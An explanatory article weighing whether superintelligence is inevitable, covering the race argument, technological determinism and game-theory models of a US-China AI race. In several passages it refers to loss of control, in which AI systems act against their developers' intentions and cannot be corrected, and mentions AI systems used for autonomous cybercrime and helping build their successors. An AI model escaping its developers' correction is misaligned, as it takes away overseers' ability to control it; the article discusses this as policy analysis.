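# Is superintelligence inevitable? The race argument and the comparisons with nuclear weapons and the internet

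## What is said to be inevitable, and by whom

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has yet shown that such a system exists, but many leading AI companies have made it their stated goal. Many developers, officials and commentators also believe that someone will build it whatever anyone else decides, because companies and states compete and none of them can risk stopping. If they are right, a law or treaty against superintelligence would waste effort or hand the lead to whoever ignored it. But people who mistakenly believe superintelligence is inevitable may give up a choice they still have.

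### The terms and the companies

There is no agreed definition of superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom means an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) count only economically relevant domains in their game-theory preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the word for a system that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed people in every paid occupation but fell short in an unpaid one would therefore meet Roussel and colleagues' definition but not the Institute's. Donald Trump also uses the word as another name for AI in general, and in that sense superintelligence already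 exists. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* mentions this habit with some scorn.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower threshold than superintelligence. It refers to a system about as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive work, though its definitions also vary. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026, American frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese competitors include Alibaba.

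These companies make a model by training a neural network on very large amounts of text and other data, using clusters of specialised chips. The network adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the data well. The companies then give it many tasks and reward it for success. Research staff choose the design, the data and the tasks, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) calls the technology closer to something grown than something made. He put that year's spending on dedicated training infrastructure at tens of billions of dollars and expected hundreds of billions in 2026. Few can afford this, and Roussel and colleagues model the race with only two states because computing power and talent are so concentrated.

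Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that since about the summer AI systems in his laboratory had increasingly helped to develop their successors, according to Common Dreams (2026). This loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement.

### Four claims under one word

People who call superintelligence inevitable may mean any of four things:

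- The eventual claim: someone will build superintelligence at some time.
- The imminent claim: someone will build it within a few years, whatever people decide now.
- The unilateral claim: no single company or state can prevent it by abstaining.
- The collective claim: no feasible agreement among companies or states can prevent it or delay it for long.

Suppose the leading states agreed to stop developing superintelligence, and the agreement held for ten years before somebody broke it and finished the work. The imminent claim would be false and the eventual claim true. The collective claim would also be false, since ten years is a long delay in this field. The unilateral claim would stand, because no country had achieved the delay by itself.

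The claim that superintelligence will eventually exist is the safest of the four to make, because it sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. It is also the least useful, because knowing that superintelligence would exist by 2200 would not help an official decide whether to license a particular data centre in 2027.

Forecasting that superintelligence will arrive soon is different from calling it inevitable, since forecasters usually assume that the work will continue. *The Problem* (2024), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. But its prediction of catastrophe is conditional on someone developing such AI this decade. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the distinction explicit in November 2026, when he announced that "Superintelligence is arriving" and, as Common Dreams reported,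 used the same post to urge his industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable.

### The race argument

The usual case for inevitability joins four premises:

1. People can build superintelligence by means that they already know or can discover.
2. Being first is worth so much, or being second costs so much, that each rival builds whatever the others do.
3. Nobody could check or enforce an agreement to stop.
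4. Once superintelligence exists, nobody can undo or contain it.

Therefore superintelligence will come, and refusal is no way to govern it.

A technical path and a large enough prize are enough for the unilateral claim that if one company stops, its rivals will carry on. The collective claim also needs the premise about enforcement, and many people accept the first claim without accepting the second. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, expects the United States and China to keep racing unless they coordinate, and calls for international coordination for that reason, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate*.

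Critics of a halt sometimes slide from one claim to the other. Roussel and colleagues give the example of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed to Alibaba's roadmap towards superintelligence and the more than $53 billion of investment behind it. The institute concluded that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may well be true, but it is an objection to stopping alone and doesn't address what would happen if China stopped too.

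The developers are confident that superintelligence is technically possible. Clark wrote that he saw no "technical blockers" ahead. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), Wang thinks that raw intelligence is no longer the obstacle and that what remains is know-how in particular fields, "plumbing, and experimentation". He was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof. Roussel and colleagues treat it as uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence. Even Clark says the technology will advance "as long as we give it the resources it needs to grow". Investors, chip makers and governments supply those resources and can withhold them. His optimism therefore supports the claim that people can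 build superintelligence, but the claim that they will build it needs separate support.

The premise about irreversibility is in tension with the premise about the prize. The most serious irreversible outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot correct them. Roussel and colleagues treat this as a harm to both the developer and the rival, and in their model, if the harm is large enough, halting serves each state's own interest. Anyone who stresses that superintelligence would be irreversible and dangerous therefore gives the racers a reason to stop. The race argument is strongest for someone who thinks a rival's victory would be permanent and loss of control is unlikely.

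### Who holds which version

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has given the simplest version of the claim that superintelligence will eventually arrive. Over dinner in 2019 he paraphrased Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs: "Technology happens because it is possible." Cade Metz reported the remark in a New York Times profile, reprinted by the NZ Herald (2023), and added that Altman believes AI will happen one way or another. In the remark, Altman did not refer to rivals, a prize or a date. He inferred that people will build a technology from the fact that they can, a step that the start-up Mechanize has since defended in an essay. Metz also reported that OpenAI's board had reserved, in its contracts with investors, the right to shut the technology down at any time. A company can keep such a right and still expect superintelligence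 to arrive, but only if it expects someone else to continue the work, in which case its prediction depends on competitors as well as on what is possible.

The fullest statement by any head of a frontier developer is Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026. It is about what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He wrote that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

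He makes three of the four claims outright. He argues that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", because the recipe, enough data and computation, is so simple. He adds that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." And if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, he argues that authoritarian countries would keep going, since nobody has a meaningful way to make them stop. He is more careful about timing. He sees a decent chance of powerful AI within one or two years and a very strong chance within the next few, but allows that progress may be much slower.

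Amodei's case is weakest on the collective claim. He writes that he does not see how anyone could persuade the autocracies to stop, but that does not show that nobody could. A few lines later he proposes to slow those same countries by several years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, giving the democracies time to build more carefully. If that worked, outsiders would have at least one way to restrain a state that refuses to restrain itself, although it would only slow that state, and Amodei expects only a "slight moderation" from it. By September 2026, when he was urging the whole industry to slow down, his position on enforcement had softened. Știrile ProTV reported him as saying that an agreement with China would need extremely strict verification and that building the system for it could take years. That delay is a much smaller obstacle than if no such system could be built.

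On 13 September 2026 a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Taken literally, this is a reason not to be the one who stops, rather than a prediction that superintelligence will arrive. A stronger version is that the loser can never catch up with the winner's exponential growth. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump is undermining his own ‘action plan’ for AI, experts say* (2025) attributes this belief to scholars of AI without naming any. In the July 2025 speech that the newspaper was covering, Trump said the country was in the competition "whether we like it or not" and went on to say that America had started it.

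### Those who reject the word

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, disputes the claim of inevitability in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. He writes that executives say AGI is coming whether we like it or not, as if technology were a natural force and not something people choose to make. He holds that inevitability is "manufactured through specific choices about funding, attention and legitimacy". In his account, the prediction helps to make itself come true, because investors put money in when AGI seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their domestic companies. Other approaches to AI are left short of funds.

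O'Sullivan adds that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. That record is a fair reason to distrust dates, though a weaker one than when he wrote. Rafizadeh relates that in 2026 OpenAI reported that thousands of its agents had together produced a formal proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize. O'Sullivan's point about choices holds up better, but it counts more against the claim that superintelligence will eventually be built than against the claim that one company can't prevent it by abstaining. Even if people's choices created the race, a company that leaves it may change nothing. His remedies are collective and offer no way out for a single competitor. They include citizens' assemblies, proof of safety before deployment, and international limits on the most dangerous research.

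The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence implicitly reject the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the statement in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the public firmly supports it. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The newsletter counted more than 50,000 of them, and the institute's own count has since passed 71,000.

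Someone can sign the Statement and still believe the eventual claim, because the prohibition ends once its two conditions are met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", in a remark collected for the institute by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Signatories can also think that superintelligence is near. Bengio expects systems that surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. But signatories have to deny the collective claim, since a prohibition that nobody could enforce would be pointless. The Statement contains no plan for enforcing one. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This is evidence that many people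 want a halt, but it doesn't show whether China and the United States could hold each other to one.

### The bomb and the internet

Both sides argue from precedent, and they cite the atomic bomb and the internet far more than any others. Altman compared OpenAI to the Manhattan Project at that dinner in 2019, and Trump's administration did the same for its national AI programme in an executive order of November 2025, as Common Dreams recounts. Some people cite the bomb as a weapon that nobody could stop, since physicists had found the principle and rival states were bound to use it, while others cite it as a weapon that states contained, since only nine have it today and none has used it in war since 1945. Both can be right, because the first lesson is about whether the bomb was avoidable and the second is about what happened afterwards. The internet is also cited in two ways, as technology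 that no government can control and as technology that flourished because governments left it alone. These two lessons are harder to reconcile, because the first implies that rules have no effect and the second that they do real damage. One way to reconcile them is to say that such rules bind only the people who obey them, which is the same worry that the race argument raises about a company or a country that stops by itself.

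## The argument that any technology that can be built will be built

Altman's remark that technology happens because it is possible would apply to the telephone or the plough as well as to AI. It briefly states technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic or by selection, and that human choices have little effect on its course. If that view is right, showing that people can build superintelligence would be enough to show that it is inevitable, regardless of anything particular to today's companies or governments.

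### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful wording of the general thesis in *The Future of Humanity*, where he calls it the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one that physical laws and material constraints allow.

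Bostrom argues that a field nobody funds still gains from progress elsewhere. Instruments improve and general understanding grows, until someone reaches the capability by an indirect route or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Research priorities therefore affect when people gain a capability but not, in the long run, which capabilities they gain.

Bostrom limits the conjecture to important, basic capabilities, and he notes that people may obtain a capability and never use it. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* extends it to every capability that the laws of physics allow. That version is much harder to believe, since people are unlikely to build every possible gadget. The conjecture also includes no timeline. Bostrom allows that if history ran again, invention might proceed slowly, without an Industrial Revolution.

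Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too difficult to achieve however long people try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent and successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. The conjecture is therefore no evidence that such a ban would fail, because anyone who asserts it already assumes the ban would fail. Bostrom's point that neglected routes get easier is a better argument against a ban. If general progress keeps making superintelligence easier to build, enforcement has to keep improving too. That is a serious problem for a permanent ban but a much smaller one for a ban of ten or twenty years.

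### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further than Bostrom. They wrote the essay for their start-up, Mechanize, which aims to automate the entire economy. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit studying AI trends that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022, according to Fortune. They believe that people will end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by much the same route, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way by banning one technology or promoting another, they say, but the water still reaches the valley floor.

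Barnett and colleagues cite, as part of their evidence, societies that developed the same technologies without any contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years. The Aztecs nonetheless had irrigation, street grids around central plazas, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately into much the same camera-like design. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies with the problem tend to find it.

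They then apply this to work, arguing that a machine can in principle do any task, and that a machine that replaces a worker can spread in a way that a tool for the worker can't. Somebody has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, however good it is, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no one there. They conclude that full automation will outcompete human labour and that someone will therefore create it. This conclusion is about jobs rather than superintelligence as such, but AI research is also a job, so automating all work would include automating the work of making AI more capable.

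Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied to the essay section by section in *Technocalvinism*. He accepts that societies often converge but denies that they must. The Aztecs knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but they didn't use it for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago doubts that explanation because people can push a wheelbarrow. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything so complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a bureaucratic state by themselves.

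These cases are strong evidence against the claim that technologies arrive in the same order and in the same way, but weaker evidence against the claim that they arrive eventually, since wheels are now common in Mexico. Drago anticipates this reply and calls it unfalsifiable. He is right, because it sets no date. The claim that superintelligence will eventually arrive has the same weakness.

Barnett and colleagues eventually narrow their opening claim. They admit that people have restrained nuclear power and human cloning. They say nuclear power could be restrained because coal, gas and other substitutes were available, and cloning because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. Their final claim is that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago objects that this is circular, because whenever people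 leave a technology alone, they can say its advantages weren't decisive. The charge is a little harsh for cloning, since anyone could have predicted that a cloned child would take as long to grow up as any other.

Their examples of failed restraint have a different weakness. Apart from nuclear weapons, they cite the attempts of Catholic monarchs to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. In all three cases, a government was trying to stop an existing technology from spreading. None shows what happens when governments try to stop anyone from building the first version of an enormously expensive technology.

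Near the end of their historical argument, Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating" a transformative technology may be possible. So they are claiming that the technology will be built eventually, and they leave open whether states could agree to a long delay. They oppose delay mainly because they think full automation would benefit people through new medical cures and much longer lives. They may be right, but that is an argument about what people should choose, which would be pointless if they had no choice.

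### What simultaneous inventions can prove

The other part of their evidence is that people have often made the same discovery independently. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of such discoveries in an article called "Are Inventions Inevitable?". The list had 148 entries, according to You On AI Field Guide's *148 Simultaneous Inventions*, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn believed that the existing culture makes inventions inevitable by giving inventors the materials and ideas they need, according to *Social Change*, a 1924 analysis of his theory. The sociologist Robert Merton later named such discoveries "multiples". Barnett and colleagues quote his view that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation.

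Their own examples include the process for smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered independently in 1886. They also cite the telephone. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical designs on the same day, 14 February 1876.

Cases like these are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up in January 1876, people would still have had the telephone, probably not much later. This supports the unilateral claim about superintelligence. But Bell and Gray both wanted to build a telephone, and no government was trying to stop them, so their case doesn't show what happens when everyone who could build something agrees not to.

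A list of inventions also leaves out the technologies that people could have built but never did. A historian would have to count those to find out what share of possible technologies gets built, and they leave no patents behind. Making Ogburn and Thomas's list longer would not help to estimate that share. Merton's comparison has the same gap because it includes only discoveries that someone made, even if only once.

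The writer Kevin Kelly, who believes that the broad path of technology is inevitable, acknowledges in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proving this would require running history again and getting the same inventions in roughly the same order. He relies instead on simultaneous inventions, on similar sequences of technology on continents that had little or no contact, and on trends that hold steady when people try to shift them, such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The separate continents are the closest thing to a second run of history, but there are only a few of them, and the technologies their peoples had in common were mostly farming, building and record-keeping. A village can begin these on a small scale, which nobody can currently do with superintelligence.

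Simultaneous inventions are also a poor guide to timing. It is hard to know that all of an invention's prerequisites exist until somebody succeeds, which makes it hard to test the usual inference that the invention follows quickly once they do. Barnett and colleagues try to get round this with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later.

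However, computing power was only one of the prerequisites, and Drago points out that several others were choices. Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT, although most people in the company did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. This estimate is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a few people have already moved the date of advanced AI by more than a ten-year moratorium would.

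### Selection by competition

Lists of inventions show a pattern but don't explain it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed an explanation in his 2015 paper "On Technological Determinism". Some scholars between the 1960s and the 1980s had written about technology as if it had a will of its own. A later school, the social constructivists, closely studied how people developed things like the bicycle and found competing ideas, dead ends and human decisions at every stage. By the time Dafoe was a doctoral student, his department thought no serious person defended such determinism. He thought the constructivists were right about the details but hadn't explained the large trends.

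He called his own theory military–economic adaptationism. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he went through the mechanism again:

1. A new technology appears, and many groups are free to ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that gives that group an advantage.
3. Its rivals come under pressure. They either adopt the technology too or lose resources to the group that did.
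4. In time, most of the groups that remain are users of the technology, whether or not anyone wanted that result.

Technology only opens the door, Dafoe said, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through." Nineteenth-century Japan is an example. The United States used its far greater military power to force Japan to open to trade, and within fifteen years Japan had overthrown its old government and started to industrialise rapidly.

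Dafoe's mechanism can also explain why people end up with technologies that make them worse off. He mentions farming, which seems to have lowered the health and welfare of the typical person for most of the time before the Industrial Revolution. Farming spread anyway, presumably because farmers could feed more children and soldiers than their neighbours.

Bertram had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, arguing that a higher level of technology raises a society's chance of surviving conflict with others, which makes technological advance probable rather than necessary. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, also argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion. In their account, this pressure can vary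 over time with the structure of the international system.

In Dafoe's account, how much selection decides depends mainly on the scale of analysis. Over centuries and whole civilisations, competition weeds out the groups that decline a useful technology, but over a few years, inside one company or ministry, particular people make the decisions. That second point is why he left the research centre he had founded and went to advise DeepMind's leaders. He says a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few people at pivotal moments in history. Selection also requires real competition and a technology that brings an advantage. Where either is missing, a group can refuse the technology and survive.

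All of this fits superintelligence less well than it fits farming or guns. Dafoe's mechanism begins with a technology that somebody already has, so it explains the spread of technologies better than their first appearance. Nobody has yet gained an advantage from superintelligence. For now, developers and governments pursue it because they expect one, and they can revise that expectation without first losing a war.

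The advantage also has to last, because selection favours those who adopt a technology only if they survive using it. In *On Inevitability* (2026), the software engineer Borretti compares humanity after superintelligence to an ant colony at Verdun blown up by a stray shell. If he is right, a state that built superintelligence would not be fitter than its rivals, and they would have no success to copy.

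A determinist can reasonably reply that competition rewards every step. Each more capable system might bring profits and military power until one of them escaped control, and nobody knows in advance which one it would be. Selection has no foresight, so it could lead competitors into a disaster that none of them would have chosen. But governments and companies do have some foresight, and whether they can act on it together depends on their incentives and how far they trust each other. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, discussing the Mechanize essay in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, writes that the determinists ignore the possibility that humanity could become better at acting as a single agent. He sees a trend in that direction, which is debatable, but even a modest agreement between rivals would reduce the competition that the determinist's argument depends on.

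### How long, and how many builders

Borretti objects that the word "inevitable" covers the entire future. On that timescale human extinction is inevitable too, and he thinks it absurd to conclude that people might as well bring it about today. He suggests saying "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. Someone could then claim that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable, and others could dispute the numbers.

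Borretti thinks those particular numbers are wrong, mainly because so few people can do the work. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and says they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. The same small group of researchers moves between them. Only the United States and China are in the race, whereas Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted nuclear weapons and even North Korea built them.

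Two companies is too low a count, since Google, Meta and xAI are also frontier developers, but the number is still small. To show how scarce the researchers are, Drago cites one who refused a billion dollars from Meta, after which the company reportedly had to add another five hundred million. A technology that depends on a few hundred such people and a few very large data centres is easier to stop than one that any competent engineer could build at home.

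This is a strong objection to the claim that no feasible agreement could delay superintelligence, because an agreement would need only a few parties. It is weaker against the claim that superintelligence will be built eventually. Computing gets cheaper and methods leak, so what only a handful of companies can do in 2026 may be within reach of many more by 2040. Having few builders also helps only if somebody can restrain them. Borretti says that the companies have little political power to oppose regulation, but that is hard to reconcile with Trump's wish to stay ahead of China. The United States and China, the two countries in the race, are also the ones outsiders would find hardest to coerce.

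Some determinists also think delay is worthwhile. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, believes that how a society produces things largely determines what kind of society it is, but rejects the Mechanize essay's stream metaphor. Keller notes that some water is in clouds and mountain lakes rather than the ocean, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much of modern technology, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. The Amish are a limited precedent, because they live inside a powerful state that nobody is about to conquer. Keller acknowledges that in feudal times stronger neighbours would have overrun less efficient societies.

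Keller's better argument is that even an inevitable outcome can be reached in better or worse ways. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. Someone who said in 1900 that independence was inevitable would have been right, but wouldn't have told Indians how it would happen, which mattered most to them. Keller doesn't want the United States to stop AI development unilaterally, and takes into account the lives that would be lost through delay. But people who speed up the technology leave everyone else less time to prepare, and Keller thinks they should defend that choice openly instead of describing themselves as "innocent agents of gravity".

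### Whether people can build superintelligence at all

Bostrom's conjecture and the Mechanize essay apply to superintelligence only if it is possible. The usual argument that it is possible starts from the human brain, a physical object that does intelligent work. Borretti adds that evolution produced the brain without planning ahead and with little ability to correct its mistakes. Given what scientists know about the physical limits of computation, he thinks it reasonable to expect that engineers can build machines that do the same work better, faster and more cheaply. This style of reasoning, which the engineer Eric Drexler named theoretical applied science, uses established physical laws and computer simulation to study systems that nobody can build yet. Bostrom considers it the best method for judging whether such systems are possible, although it won't always produce a clear yes or no.

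This kind of reasoning makes it likely that superintelligence is physically possible, but it doesn't show that people can design it. To judge that, we have to look at how the work is going. Borretti wrote in August 2026 that in five years AI had gone from barely stringing a sentence together to autonomous cybercrime. He understates what the models of 2021 could do, since they could already write fluent paragraphs, but the change is still large. OpenAI's reported Navier–Stokes proof and the recursive self-improvement that Amodei described are also from 2026.

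Developers have also been able to rely on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the computing power and data that go into a model and how accurately it predicts text. Clark writes that they "delivered on their promise", and Dafoe compares them to Moore's law because they seem to let developers forecast the size and performance of models years ahead. But predictive accuracy is only an indirect measure of intelligence, and nobody knows what level of accuracy, if any, would amount to superintelligence.

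Clark describes people who think AGI is impossible as technology pessimists, but the best-known critics of today's methods mostly think it is possible. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that large language models won't reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack a working model of the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are too unreliable outside familiar cases and need explicit symbolic reasoning alongside them. Both accept that machines could one day match people by another route, but they dispute the claim that AGI is imminent and disagree with the method the companies have chosen.

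Recent results have weakened their case without refuting it. Mathematics used to be a standard example of what language models did badly, and it is now one of the things they do best. But a computer can check a formal proof or run a piece of code, which gives developers a clear signal to train on, and much of people's work can't be checked this way. If LeCun is right, the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a method that will not reach superintelligence, and getting there will take a better idea. No one knows when that idea would come, or whether it would need the giant data centres that, Borretti argues, make it possible to stop the present effort.

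## The race as a game: when stopping is and is not rational

Even if people can build superintelligence, they might decide not to. But the second premise of the race argument is that the prize makes each rival build it regardless of what the others do. One way to test that premise is with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

A game has players, the choices open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A choice is a dominant strategy if it gives a player the best payoff whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can get a better payoff by changing only their own choice. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is a Nash equilibrium, since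 neither friend gains by switching to the other shop alone. Going to a particular shop isn't a dominant strategy, though, because each friend's best choice depends on where the other goes.

Anyone who accepts the race argument's second premise therefore believes that racing is a dominant strategy.

### Three games

Racing is the dominant strategy if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. In the standard story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs below to represent the view that countries should race. Each cell gives country A's payoff and then country B's, and the numbers show only how each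 country ranks the outcomes.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by stopping. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. Promising to stop doesn't help, because each country gains by breaking the promise. A government can solve this problem for two companies in its territory by punishing whichever races, but the United States and China have no government above them.

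The trust dilemma differs only in that each country's best outcome is for both to stop. It is also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone.

| Trust dilemma | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by stopping if B stops, and by racing if B races. Both countries stopping and both racing are Nash equilibria. Two countries may still race, but only because each expects the other to.

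In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each wants the other to swerve, but both would rather lose face than crash.

| Chicken | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here A should race if B stops and stop if B races. The stable outcomes are the two in which one country races and the other stops.

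So "each must race" follows only in the prisoner's dilemma. But chicken still gives no reason to hope that nobody will build superintelligence, because one country can build it alone. The trust dilemma is the only one of the three games in which both countries can stop and neither has a reason to start again.

### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of an AI race in their 2016 paper "Racing to the Precipice". Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and a team that cuts corners is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. According to Roussel and colleagues, Armstrong and his co-authors found that competition leads teams to skimp on safety and that the danger can grow with the number of teams. The risk can also rise with enmity between the teams, meaning how much each would mind another's victory.

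Their most surprising result is that teams can become more dangerous when they know more about each other's progress, plausibly because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that skipping a few precautions could put it ahead. A team that can't see its rivals has less idea how much it would need to skip. This is a problem for arms control, which depends on openness, but inspectors could check whether a country is keeping a promise to stop without publishing how close it had come to success.

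Armstrong and his co-authors studied how careful teams would be once they were in a race. They didn't explain why anyone would enter one, and they assumed that a disaster couldn't harm a team more than victory would benefit it. Later models differ on both points.

### Comparing the prize with the risk

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the decision to speed up. Two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and neglect risk. Being first to AGI is worth A, and being second is worth B. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war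 between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a one-in-four chance of being first. If both countries keep to the baseline, each can expect 6. Accelerating alone adds 0.25 × 8, or 2, before the shared cost is subtracted. With a shared cost of 1, a country that accelerates alone can expect 7, so it has a reason to accelerate. With a shared cost of 3, it can expect 5, so it has no reason to accelerate unless it thinks the other country will. The prize and the countries' hostility are the same in both cases.

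The report's title therefore describes only one of its two results. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues model whether countries would build AGI carefully. They assume that exactly one country is certain to build it, and even their baseline strategy is a way of building it, so their model is not evidence that AGI is inevitable.

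Abraham and colleagues also consider a version played over many rounds. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who care enough about the future can keep each other cooperating by threatening to retaliate, as long as they don't know which round is the last. If they do know, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. AGI would end the game without warning, so in this version it has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. Until it does, the countries earn returns from lesser AI systems.

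They find that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and a steady pace brings large benefits in the meantime. According to their formula, the approach of AGI makes cooperation harder only when the gain from accelerating exceeds the risk. When the risk is greater, the approach of AGI gives each country more reason to hold back, as long as the other does too.

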